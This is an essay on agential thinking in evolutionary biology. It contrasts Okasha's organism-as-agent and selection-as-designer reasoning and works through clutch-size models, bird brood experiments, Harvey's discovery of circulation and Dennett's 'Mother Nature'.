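# Organism as Agent and Natural Selection as Designer: Two Forms of Agential Thinking in Biology

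## Two ways of describing evolution as if someone were choosing

Agential thinking is the practice of explaining something by treating it as if it chose means to reach a goal. Evolutionary biologists routinely write that a bird "prefers" one nest site to another, that a gene "tries" to get copies of itself into the next generation, or that natural selection "designed" the eye. Most will say, if pressed, that they mean it as a metaphor. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named the practice in 2009. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguished two forms of it, one that treats something that evolved, usually an organism, as the agent, and one that treats natural selection itself as the agent. Neither philosopher gave a precise definition, so Veit (2021) supplied one in *Agential thinking*, which the opening sentence roughly follows. Machine-learning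 researchers talk in the same two ways, about what a trained model wants and about what its training wants.

A cactus has spines, and animals that would otherwise eat it mostly leave it alone. A biologist might say that the cactus protects itself with its spines. Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, takes this example from page 26 of the book and explains that it treats the cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive across generations, and the spines as a strategy it adopts to that end. The biologist might also say that natural selection gave the cactus its spines to keep animals off. In this description, the cactus is passive and selection is the agent that chose spines over some other defence.

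A third account involves no agent. Among the ancestors of today's cactus, some plants had more or stiffer spines than others (variation). Seedlings tended to resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). Animals ate less of the spinier plants, which therefore left more surviving offspring on average than their neighbours (differential reproduction). So the share of spiny plants grew with each generation.

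A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Let *p* be the share of spiny plants, *s* the average number of surviving offspring that a spiny plant leaves, and *n* the average for a plant without spines. If offspring always resemble their parent, the share of spiny plants in the next generation is

*p′* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*n*)

Take some invented figures: spiny plants start at 10% of the population and leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others leave. After one generation their share is 10.9%, and after fifty it is about 93%. The formula has no term for what the cactus is after and none for what selection intends. (It also holds *s* and *n* fixed, which is a real simplification. Spines might be worth less once nearly every plant has them and the animals have nothing softer to turn to.)

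### Fitness, adaptation and two kinds of explanation

In that formula, *s* and *n* are fitnesses. Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or a type of organism, to later generations, measured here by the average number of surviving offspring per plant. If lightning kills a spiny cactus before it sets seed, it leaves no offspring, but it was still fitter than a smooth neighbour that happened to leave ten seedlings, because its expected contribution was higher. If fitness meant actual rather than expected contribution, "survival of the fittest" would mean only the survival of those who survive. In the podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Big Biology's hosts repeat this familiar complaint before they interview Okasha.

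Counting an organism's offspring is the wrong way to measure its fitness when relatives affect one another's reproduction. A worker honeybee who spends her life raising the queen's brood has few offspring or none. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness, which adds up an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighting each relative by how closely related it is. According to the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), theory identifies the individual organism as the agent, with its own fitness as the goal when no relatives interact and inclusive fitness as the goal when they do. A claim that an organism "aims at fitness" therefore needs to specify which measure it means.

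An adaptation is a trait that spread, or persisted, because of an effect that raised its bearers' fitness. Okasha describes adaptations as "traits that confer a fitness advantage and have evolved for that reason" (p. 25, quoted by Wilson). The second half is a claim about history, which a trait's present usefulness does not establish. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise that doctors find useful, but hearts did not spread because of the noise. Similarly, if a cactus's spines also shade its stem, they are an adaptation for shade only if the shade too helped spiny plants leave more offspring.

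Because adaptation is a matter of history, biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation. A proximate explanation describes how the organism works now, such as how buds on a cactus stem grow hard spines instead of green leaves. An ultimate explanation describes the history of selection behind those workings, such as what spines did for earlier plants that had them. Ernst Mayr made the distinction standard with a 1961 article. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen listed four questions to ask about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Biologists usually count the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate.

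Agential descriptions are easily mistaken for the wrong kind of explanation. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and one explanation biologists give is that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that this is hopeless as a proximate explanation. The bee's nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid, and hormones drive what she does. It can still be a good ultimate explanation, provided that everyone understands "what the bee wants" to mean the effect for which egg-eating evolved.

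Both "the cactus protects itself" and "selection gave it spines" are ultimate descriptions. They are about why the spines evolved, and neither says how a spine grows. They differ only in whether the imaginary chooser is the cactus or natural selection.

### The product of selection and the process

Okasha calls it "type 1" agential thinking when a biologist treats a product of evolution as an agent, and "type 2" when the biologist treats the process of natural selection itself as the agent. Plainer names are organism-as-agent reasoning and selection-as-designer reasoning. For example, "the cactus protects itself" is type 1, and "selection gave the cactus spines" is type 2.

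The plainer name for type 1 is a little too narrow, since the agent can also be a gene. Wilson's example is the red fire ant, whose workers kill queens that carry two copies of one version of a gene called *Gp-9*. The workers also carry another version, and they probably detect the difference by smell. Someone thinking in terms of genes would say that this other version is trying to eliminate its competitor. Wilson is not sure that this example requires treating the gene as the agent, because whole ants do the detecting and killing and could be treated as the agents instead.

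The agent can also be a group, but Gardner accepts this only where selection within the group is absent or negligible, as it is among genetically identical members. The cells of a body are roughly such a group. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, he writes, a biologist can legitimately describe it either as a cell maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole organism's response to infection.

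All of this is still type 1, because genes and colonies are among the things that evolve. Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" may sound more abstract than a cactus that protects itself, but it is the same type of description and is unrelated to the idea that evolution as a whole has a goal.

What could make such talk more than a manner of speaking? Wilson, citing pages 22 to 28 of the book, gives three kinds of biological fact that Okasha thinks can ground it, any one of which may be enough:

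- **Goal-directedness.** Some processes arrive at the same end from different starting points and in spite of disturbances. The human body, for example, holds the water content of the blood at about 90%.
- **Flexible behaviour.** Some organisms do different things in different circumstances. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the machinery for digesting lactose in some conditions and not in others.
- **Adaptation.** The organism has traits that evolved because of what they did for its ancestors' fitness.

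Adaptation is the main justification for describing living things as agents. In 2022, Okasha doubted that goal-directed processes form a single natural class. A tadpole's development into a frog and a salmon's return to its home stream work in quite different ways, and Okasha suggests that such cases may have in common only that they seem purposeful to human observers. Wilson reports him as saying that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, which leaves adaptation as the only reason to treat a gene as an agent. The spines of a cactus are in much the same position because they do nothing once grown, so if anything justifies saying that the cactus protects itself, it is the evolutionary history of its spines. Okasha makes the point about a stag's antlers, where it makes sense to ask what they are for but not what their goal is.

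None of this requires that the cactus really be an agent. Okasha told Big Biology that biologists borrow the most demanding notion of agency, that of a being that represents a goal in its mind and acts to achieve it, and apply it to creatures that plainly have no such representation. He asks whether this is scientifically useful. Some philosophers and biologists make the much stronger claim that every organism literally has agency, a capacity for self-determining activity that neither physiology nor natural selection explains. *Biological agency* finds this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Even if that criticism is entirely right, biologists can still reason about the cactus as if it were an agent, because doing so doesn't assume that it has such a capacity.

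### Darwin, Wallace and Pittendrigh on purposive language

People explained living things by the choices of an agent long before the theory of natural selection. Darwin found a mechanism that needed no agent, but he described it as if it were one. He wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, "favouring the good and rejecting the bad". He meant these phrases as metaphors and later said so. Okasha treats the scrutinising passage as the original case of type 2 thinking, and considers Darwin cavalier about the risk of such metaphors.

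Some readers took the words literally. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, kept meeting such readers, and he described two recent cases in a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866. An anonymous article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had accused Darwin of not seeing that natural selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to keep constant watch, as a breeder does over his animals. A book by the French philosopher Paul Janet, which Wallace knew from a review, seemed to make the same objection that selection could not work without thought and direction.

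Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with human breeders, and Darwin's habit of personifying nature. He overstated the last charge somewhat. The letter's modern editors note that two of the phrases he complains about, nature "preferring" and nature "seeking only the good of the species", do not occur in the *Origin*. But he also quoted a sentence that does, in which man selects for his own good and Nature only for that "of the being which she tends". Darwin left it unchanged in every later edition.

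Wallace proposed replacing "natural selection" with Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". He thought Spencer's phrase stated the facts plainly, whereas "natural selection" was a metaphor, and a slightly wrong one, because nature exterminates the worst variations more than it picks out the best. He admitted that he was very prone to personifying nature himself. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he crossed out "natural selection" in his own copy of the *Origin* and pencilled Spencer's phrase in the margin.

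In his reply of 5 July 1866, Darwin agreed that "survival of the fittest" had advantages, but his one great objection was that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. This grammatical objection shows how the metaphor enters descriptions of evolution. A writer who wants to describe a long and complicated process in short sentences needs a subject for the verbs, and "natural selection" can be the subject of "scrutinises", "preserves" and "rejects". Used this way, it reads like someone's name. In the fifth edition of 1869, Darwin compromised by keeping "natural selection" as his main term and adding "survival of the fittest" to the title of his fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text. The new phrase also caused misunderstanding, because many people took "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest.

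By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists worried that in rejecting the idea that evolution follows a plan, they might also reject the true idea that a migrating bird or a developing embryo behaves very much as if it were heading somewhere. Teleology, the old word for explanation by ends or purposes, covered both ideas. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the purposiveness of organisms alone. According to Okasha, the aim was to have an objective, scientifically respectable notion of goal-directedness and to separate it sharply from discredited ideas such as a plan in the evolutionary process. George Williams, Mayr and others adopted the word, though they did not all define it in the same way.

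Pittendrigh, like Okasha sixty years later, distinguished the organisms that evolution produces from evolution itself, but the two applied different concepts to organisms. Pittendrigh treated teleonomy as a real property of activities like the salmon's journey upstream, one that a physiologist could study. Organism-as-agent reasoning is a way of stating ultimate explanations, and a biologist can use it even for a trait that isn't an activity, such as a cactus spine.

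Okasha concludes that treating an organism as an agent is scientifically justifiable in certain cases, chiefly when its traits evolved to serve one overall goal, its fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. But he considers it generally bad to treat natural selection as a designer, because this encourages people to think of evolution as directed towards something. He disagrees here with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defends talk of "Mother Nature" as a designer.

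## How reasoning about the organism as an agent works

Great tits usually lay eight or nine eggs. To explain why they don't lay four, or fourteen, a biologist can suppose that the female chose the number and then work out which number would have served her best. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the mid-twentieth century that birds lay the clutch that leaves the most offspring in the next generation. Where chicks depend on their parents for food, he thought, the limit is how much food the parents can bring. As a procedure, the reasoning goes like this:

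1. Name the agent and its goal. Here the agent is the female bird, and her goal is to leave as many offspring as possible that survive to breed.
2. List her options, which are the numbers of eggs she could lay.
3. State the constraints. Parents can bring only so much food, so each chick in a large brood gets less.
4. Work out which option serves the goal best under those constraints.
5. Derive a prediction that someone can check, such as what will happen if an experimenter adds a chick to the nest.
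6. Run the test. If the prediction fails, look for a wrong or missing constraint, and test the revised version on new evidence.

The theoretical biologist Alan Grafen has given these steps a formal vocabulary. In his terms, the organism chooses an "instrument" (the trait) from a "feasible set" (the options) to maximise an "objective function" (some measure of fitness).

As with the cactus, the bird doesn't need to plan or want anything. Selection on an inherited tendency to lay more or fewer eggs can produce birds that lay as if they had calculated how many to lay, and the mechanism inside them can be crude. Pied flycatchers lay smaller clutches as the season goes on, and the average for a given date is the same from year to year. Alatalo and Lundberg (1989), in *Clutch size of the Pied Flycatcher Ficedula hypoleuca*, take this rigidity as a sign that the females use rather rough rules of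 thumb.

### Clutch size with invented numbers

Suppose each chick in a brood of *n* survives to breed with probability 1 − 0.1*n*. A lone chick has a 90% chance, and each additional chick lowers every chick's chance by ten percentage points. The third column of the table gives the expected number of survivors, *n*(1 − 0.1*n*). The last two columns also include a loss to the parent.

| Eggs | Each chick's chance of surviving | Expected survivors | Future offspring the parent loses | Net |
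| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

If only survivors from this brood matter, the best clutch size is five eggs, which gives 2.5 survivors. A sixth egg would reduce the number of survivors among the other chicks by more than it added.

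Suppose that the birds actually lay four. The biologist goes back to the constraints and notices that the calculation treats the parent as if she would never breed again. Raising chicks wears a parent out, and she may die before the next season or raise fewer young in it. If each egg reduces her future offspring by 0.2, the fifth egg isn't worth laying, because it adds only 0.1 survivors now. The fourth is still worth laying because it adds 0.3, so the best clutch is four, for a net gain of 1.6.

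More generally, if each egg reduces the parent's future offspring by *c*, the best clutch is 5(1 − *c*), rounded to a whole number of eggs. A biologist who measures *c* separately can use this formula to predict the clutch, but inferring *c* = 0.2 from a clutch of four only fits the model to the observation and does not yet test it.

Eric Charnov and John Krebs published a model of this kind in 1974. *Cost of reproduction in birds* (1988) works through a version in which a brood of eleven yields the most surviving young, but the best brood size is nine when parental mortality rises with brood size. This shift results from a difference in parental survival of only 40% versus 44%, which a field study could easily miss.

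### Experiments on tits and flycatchers

Watching nests is a poor way to test such a model because birds differ in their circumstances. In many species the clutch size that produces the most fledglings (young that leave the nest alive) is larger than the most common one, but this can happen even when no bird lays too few eggs. Suppose each chick in a clutch of *n* survives with probability 1 − *n*/6 on a poor territory and 1 − *n*/14 on a rich one. The best clutch is then three on the poor territory, with 1.5 survivors, and seven on the rich one, with 3.5. If every female laid the best clutch for her territory, an observer would see larger clutches doing better, although any female who laid one more egg would have fewer surviving chicks.

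So experimenters move chicks between nests. Göran Högstedt did this with magpies in 1980 and found that parents fledged fewer young whether he enlarged or reduced their broods. In 1988 Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery put forward the same idea for great tits as the individual optimization hypothesis, which holds that the best number of eggs varies from bird to bird and that each bird lays the number that is best for it.

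The ten-year test by Pettifor and colleagues (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, shows how much the result depends on what one counts. They followed 1,392 great tit nests and changed the size of the brood in 575 of them. Nests that ended up with at least two more young than the original clutch fledged 10.96 on average, against 8.68 for nests within one of the original number and 5.68 for nests at least two short. Judging by fledglings alone, one would conclude that great tits lay too few eggs. But the chicks in enlarged broods were lighter, and selection depends on how many go on to breed. The number of these recruits per nest peaked when the brood was 0.42 of a chick larger than the original clutch, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Parents survived equally well however their brood size was changed, so recruits alone were a fair measure of success.

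The groups with at least two more or two fewer young contain 746 nests, 171 more than the researchers altered. The extra nests must have lost eggs or chicks naturally, perhaps for reasons that also harmed the remaining young. But when Pettifor and colleagues looked only at nests without such early losses, the peak hardly moved (0.44). They also found that, among birds that had to rear the same number of chicks, those that had laid larger clutches produced more recruits, as one would expect if a large clutch is a sign of parents in good condition.

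Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland published a similar experiment in 1988 on collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland, where most surviving young return to breed near their birthplace, so researchers can find them again. According to Alatalo and Lundberg, parents with enlarged broods fledged more young, but these young survived less well, and the control nests produced the most recruits. One or two extra chicks did not reduce the parents' own survival.

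Alatalo and Lundberg experimented on pied flycatchers at 204 nests near Uppsala. They added or removed one or two chicks at some nests and swapped chicks between control nests. Fewer than 1% of the young birds returned, so they estimated survival from fledging weight, using data on 1,768 young collared flycatchers. Enlarged broods fledged more young than the controls but yielded no more estimated survivors, and reduced broods yielded fewer. This is weaker evidence than a count of recruits because it relies on another species' survival rates.

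Results also differed between the two years of that study. The summer of 1983 was warm and dry, and females would have gained by laying more eggs. In 1984 it rained on eight of the nine days when most nests held chicks close to fledging, and extra chicks brought no benefit. Yet average clutches were almost identical, at 6.82 and 6.78 eggs. A female has to lay before she can know what weather her chicks will meet, so Alatalo and Lundberg suggest that females can respond only to what is predictable at laying. This constraint is sensible, but it was added after the result, and critics charge that biologists can always invent a constraint or a cost to save a prediction.

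Other experiments went against the hypothesis. Tinbergen and Both (1999), in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, equalised the sizes of great tit broods that had hatched on the same date from clutches of different sizes. If each female had matched her clutch to her own condition or her local food supply, females that had laid more eggs should have done better with the equalised broods. Over three years the evidence for this was weak, and the manipulation had no effect on the number of recruits and surviving parents in the next season.

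Studies of real birds give only weak support for the harm to parents that the invented example relied on. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 58 estimates from brood experiments with 20 from natural variation. Experimentally enlarging broods slightly lowered parental survival. For a parent with an even chance of surviving the year, the average reduction was about 1.3 percentage points per extra egg, with a margin of error that included no effect. The effect was clearer when enlargement was measured relative to the species' usual clutch. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, as in the example of the rich and poor territories. In Winder and colleagues' projections, birds that laid somewhat more than their species' average had slightly higher fitness. The reduction in parental survival therefore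 seems too small to explain why birds don't lay more eggs, although larger clutches might harm parents in some other way.

By the same reasoning, parents in species with good prospects of breeding again should be less willing to work harder for an enlarged brood, because they have more to lose. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, tested this on 313 estimates from 62 studies of 31 bird species. Parents did give more care to enlarged broods and less to reduced ones, as the theory predicts. But adult survival, usual clutch size and the number of broods per year explained little, if any, of the variation between species. McKinnon and colleagues suggest that adding or removing chicks may change more than the value of the brood, for instance by altering how parents perceive the risk from predators. If so, the experiments were not a clean test of the prediction,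 but this explanation would need independent evidence.

The method has worked best on the fairly specific question of whether parents would leave more breeding offspring if they had a different number of chicks. Even there, the answer varies between studies.

### When an organism has no single goal

The clutch-size calculation subtracts future offspring from present ones to get a single net figure. This makes sense only if the traits that affect present and future offspring evolved to serve the same end. Okasha's condition of unity of purpose extends this requirement to the whole organism. Wilson reports that Okasha compares it to the psychological unity a person needs before others can make sense of her actions by her beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks that treating an organism that lacks unity of purpose as an agent hinders understanding.

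It fails in some flowering plants that make no pollen. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, and most of a plant's genes are in the nuclei of its cells and pass to offspring through both. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and in most species these pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial gene therefore loses nothing if the plant stops making pollen, and it gains if the plant puts the saved resources into extra seeds.

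In another invented example, an ordinary plant makes 10 seeds and fathers another 10 on its neighbours. A plant with the mitochondrial gene for male sterility makes 12 seeds and fathers none, so it has 12 offspring instead of 20. A nuclear gene has an even chance of entering each seed, so its expected copies fall from 10 to 6. But the mitochondrial gene spreads, because it enters 12 seeds, while an ordinary plant's mitochondrial genes enter only 10.

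A biologist who asks what a plant is trying to achieve by being male sterile will not find a good answer. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be a goal of the mitochondrial genes that cause it, because it helps those genes reach later generations.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for some other end destroyed it, hardly any organism would qualify as an agent, because conflicts between genes inside one body are common. Okasha evidently means something less strict, but Wilson argues that a condition that allows some disunity no longer forces anyone to stop treating the plant as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead. One could equally say that the plant "tolerates" male sterility, or has decided on the whole to put up with it. People's motives conflict too, and we still treat them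 as agents except in extreme cases.

Wilson is right that the condition draws no sharp line, but his alternative description of the plant explains very little. With the numbers above, a biologist who treats the plant as the agent will predict that it keeps making pollen, because 20 is more than 12. Treating the mitochondrial gene as the agent gives the opposite prediction, which is correct here. Someone who says that the plant tolerates sterility has learned the outcome first and then found a mental state to match it. A biologist can still treat the same plant as an agent when asking how deep its roots should grow, provided that its nuclear and mitochondrial genes gain from the same answer. It therefore seems better to require unity of purpose for each trait separately than for the organism as a whole.

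### Whether the agent adds anything to the calculation

Okasha finds it odd that biologists reason this way. Early in his book he remarks that scientists do not usually get far by treating things as if they had attributes they lack. Gardner replies that scientists do this constantly. Physicists use point masses and perfectly straight lines, and biologists who study cycles in rabbit populations find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, even though populations contain only whole rabbits. Gardner argues that scientists judge such fictions by whether they help produce hypotheses that survive testing, not by how well they describe rabbits, and he wants philosophers to judge the agent concept in the same way.

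He also denies that agential thinking commits biologists to perfect adaptation. A trait can have an optimal value even if organisms don't reach it. Biologists mostly want to explain variation, so they need to know how the optimum changes with circumstances. In the invented example, the best clutch falls from four eggs to three if the cost per egg rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Even if every bird in two populations with these different costs laid one egg too many, the prediction that birds with a higher cost per egg lay fewer eggs would still hold.

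Gardner argues that an optimum makes no sense without an agent and a goal, because the optimum is whatever best realises the agent's goal. Taken literally, this is too strong. A soap film settles into the shape with the smallest area its frame allows, and a physicist can calculate that shape without assigning the film a goal. Likewise, the table of clutch sizes has a highest number in its last column whether or not anyone imagines a bird choosing a clutch size.

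Thinking of the organism as an agent helps in deciding which column to maximise. Someone who thinks about a bird with a whole life ahead of her is likely to notice that this year's brood is not all that matters. Gardner bases his own case for treating the individual organism as the agent on a theorem of the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Gardner adds that people solve logical problems much more easily when someone restates them in terms of agents with goals. He cites no experiments for this psychological claim, but it is plausible enough as a description of how biologists come up with ideas. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, likewise think that goal-directed explanations can be shorter and require less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

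Biologists' wide use of the method does not show that it helps them. They might have made the same or better predictions using equations for gene frequencies, and a habit of thought can persist because it is comfortable. Showing that the agent concept itself is useful would require comparing research done with it and without it, which is much harder than counting successful predictions.

Gardner and Okasha agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Okasha concludes that no theorem guarantees that natural selection maximises fitness, and that biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted must justify this empirically. Gardner doesn't claim such a guarantee either. They disagree about cases where two descriptions yield the same prediction. One example is a herd of genetically identical deer that all run fast. By Gardner's account, Okasha would call their speed an adaptation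 of each deer, and would call it an adaptation of the herd only if it had some explicitly social aspect. Gardner thinks either description will do, as with the white blood cell, because what is best for one deer is also best for the herd, so no test could favour one description over the other. The choice doesn't affect predictions of how fast the deer will run, but if one wants to know what the speed evolved for, it is reasonable to ask, as Okasha does, whether it is an adaptation of the individual or the herd.

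### The claim that organisms really are agents

Gardner and Okasha don't claim that a great tit's agency made her clutch size evolve, but those who hold that organisms literally have agency do give it roughly this kind of role. *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, by Fulda, cites the philosopher Denis Walsh, among others, for the view that this agency is fundamental to explaining biological phenomena. The evolutionary ecologist Sonia Sultan and her colleagues propose that organisms' capacity to respond to their circumstances shapes how traits develop, what offspring inherit and how new traits arise. They think this proposal fills gaps in other approaches to evolution.

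Bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live in colonies, show where the views differ. Desmond and Huneman mention in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* that some of them grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from sea slugs. Someone who treats the bryozoan as if it were an agent will say that growing spines only when slugs are nearby is the best policy, since having spines also has disadvantages, and that selection favoured ancestors that did this. On the literal view, the animal is pursuing a purpose of its own, and one cannot fully explain the spines without mentioning that purpose.

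Desmond and Huneman point out a limit to explanations by purpose. Stags lock antlers to gain access to mates, but if one asks why stags want mates, the most plausible answer is that those that didn't compete left no descendants. Yet they also think that nobody has managed to explain behaviour without agency. Following Kant, they hold that rational beings cannot avoid seeing organisms as agents, although agency is not a property of organisms in the way that mass is.

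In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Gawne attack the literal view. They argue that "goal" has no clear meaning here until someone brings natural selection back in. If a goal is any state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points, then death is a goal of every animal. Sultan and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the organism reach the state through "adaptive" responses, but then one has to say which responses are adaptive. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Whether this is adaptive depends on whether such males leave more offspring than males that hold back, which is a question about selection.

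A defender who wants to show that agency is something more would need cases in which an organism's own goals differ from those selection would give it, and lead to different predictions. DiFrisco and Gawne consider some candidates. Certain insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, and so seem to pursue a goal that works against their reproduction. But past selection explains why they respond to such surfaces, and a change in their surroundings explains why the response now fails. People can adopt goals unconnected with fitness, such as winning a game, but they do so by representing those goals in their minds, which at most a few other species can do. DiFrisco and Gawne find no third kind of goal-directedness, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, that would need its own concept. DiFrisco has since told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept,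 traditionally used to describe human behaviour.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that it would be bold to claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and that such a claim should meet a high standard of proof. But he objects that DiFrisco and Gawne direct their criticism too broadly. Proponents do differ, and hardly anyone would dispute a biologist who says only that organisms respond flexibly to their surroundings. Anyone who wants agency to explain more than this still needs a prediction that does not already follow from selection and physiology.

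## How reasoning about selection as a designer works

The clutch-size calculation started from a goal and worked out the trait. Selection-as-designer reasoning usually runs the other way. The biologist has the trait in front of her and wants to know what it is for, so she treats it as an archaeologist treats an unfamiliar tool:

1. Pick a trait that looks too intricate or too costly to be an accident.
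2. Suppose that it solves some problem for the organism.
3. Ask what a designer would have wanted it for, given the materials to hand.
4. Work out what else should be true if that is its purpose, and check.
5. Translate the answer back into history. "The designer wanted it for X" becomes "ancestors with this trait did X better, and so left more offspring".

Engineers who take apart a rival's machine go through the first four steps and call it reverse engineering. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) gives the example of a hammer head found in a dig. The hole in it shows the shape of one end of the missing handle, because the two parts must once have fitted together. A palaeontologist infers an animal's body from one fossil bone in the same way. Someone who knew only the physical properties of the hammer head, and didn't assume it was for anything, could infer almost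 nothing about the handle.

### The valves in the veins

William Harvey's discovery that blood circulates is a famous case of this reasoning, made more than two centuries before the theory of natural selection. Physicians who followed Galen believed that veins carry blood outwards to the body, which uses it up. In 1603 Harvey's teacher at Padua, Hieronymus Fabricius, described small flaps inside the veins. He thought they slowed the outward flow to keep blood from pooling in the hands and feet.

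Robert Boyle reported that he once asked Harvey what had made him think that blood circulates. Harvey said he had noticed that the valves in the veins let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it, and he did not believe that nature had placed so many valves "without design". A designer who wanted to send blood to the limbs through the veins would not fit them with valves that block it. It would make more sense to send the blood through the arteries and return it through the veins.

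Harvey could check the consequences of this guess, and he reported the results in his 1628 book. In the neck, blood returning to the heart flows downwards, and the valves of the jugular veins open downwards, so they would not keep blood out of the feet. When he tied a band around an arm, the veins swelled and the valves stood out as little knots. He could stroke blood past a valve towards the heart, but not back. He also calculated that a heart expelling half an ounce per beat would pump 500 ounces in a thousand beats, or about half an hour. That is far more than the body contains or could make from food in that time. He never saw how blood gets from the arteries to the veins. Marcello Malpighi found the connecting capillaries in frog lungs in 1661.

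Harvey got his hypothesis from the question about a designer and then supported it with experiments and arithmetic. The origin of the hypothesis is a little uncertain, because Boyle published the conversation some thirty years after Harvey's death, and Harvey's own book gives great weight to the quantity of blood. Harvey did not need step 5, the claim about ancestors, which no experiment on a living arm can establish.

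### Dennett's case for Mother Nature

Dennett thinks that reasoning about natural selection as a designer works because selection really does respond to reasons, although it has no mind. His argument uses the intentional stance, a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett judges whether a thing deserves this treatment by whether the treatment reveals regularities that a purely physical description would miss.

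Dennett's best-known example is a ground-nesting bird that flutters away from an approaching predator as if its wing were broken. In a 1983 passage that von Bülow quotes, he writes out the reasoning that would justify this behaviour. The bird cannot protect her chicks from a predator that finds them, and this one soon will unless something distracts it. The predator would chase her if it thought it could catch her, and it would think so if she seemed unable to fly. She should therefore pretend to have a broken wing.

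No bird goes through this argument. But Dennett holds that the display evolved because of its power to deceive, and that to explain why it occurs on just these occasions, we must pick out that power from countless other facts about the bird's ancestry. He asks who recognised the reason if the bird did not, and answers "Mother Nature", adding "That is to say: nobody." He calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, which is a reason why a trait is useful that nobody, including the organism, needs to represent.

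A free-floating rationale can also explain why an animal doesn't do something. Killdeer, North American plovers that perform the broken-wing display to predators, tend instead to puff themselves up and run at a cow that is about to tread on the nest. The rationale for feigning injury depends on the intruder wanting to eat the bird, and a cow doesn't.

Dennett also defends the assumption of good design as a way of making discoveries. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), in a passage that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, he writes that biologists have repeatedly taken something in nature for a blunder and later found that they had missed its purpose. Francis Crick named this experience Orgel's Second Rule, after his colleague Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." DBx applies the lesson to markets, which nobody designed either. The rule is sensible advice to keep looking,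 but it is poor evidence that any particular oddity has a purpose, because people rarely retell the cases in which biologists looked and found nothing.

Against the objection that a real designer thinks while selection only sorts whatever variants arise, Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, argues that selection and human engineers differ only in degree. He accepts that selection can only filter, so the most one can say is that it will preserve a suitable variant if one arises. He also agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin that selection has no foresight and that no principle guarantees an optimal outcome. But human engineers range from the brilliant to the dull and habit-bound, who adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them, and Dennett sees no point on this scale at which real sensitivity to reasons begins. He concludes that biologists explaining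 adaptations and psychologists explaining actions give the same sort of explanation, applied over very different spans of time.

This is a good argument against the view that human designers always see the right answer, but it is less convincing about the distance between the dullest engineer and natural selection. Even an unimaginative engineer can see from a drawing that a bridge would fall down, whereas selection removes a bad design only when animals that have it die or fail to breed.

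Dennett's concessions also limit what the method can predict. The philosopher Jon Ringen had written that optimality principles predict how snails will evolve in response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett replied that they predict only that the best response will emerge or that it won't. The snails might instead die out and take the parasite with them, or both might continue unchanged indefinitely. He says we can count only on finding a rationale in hindsight. This limit fits the procedure above, which begins with a trait that already exists.

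### Dennett and Okasha in 2019

In 2019 the journal *Metascience* published three reviews of Okasha's book together with his reply. Dennett praised the book in his review, "Clever Evolution", a title that recalls Orgel's rule. Veit (2021) reports in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that Dennett predicted it might become the standard text for biologists "unable to resist both function talk and agent talk". Hannah Rubin, a philosopher who works on evolutionary game theory, called her review "The Rationality of Mother Nature" and defended selection-as-designer reasoning, which Okasha had rejected.

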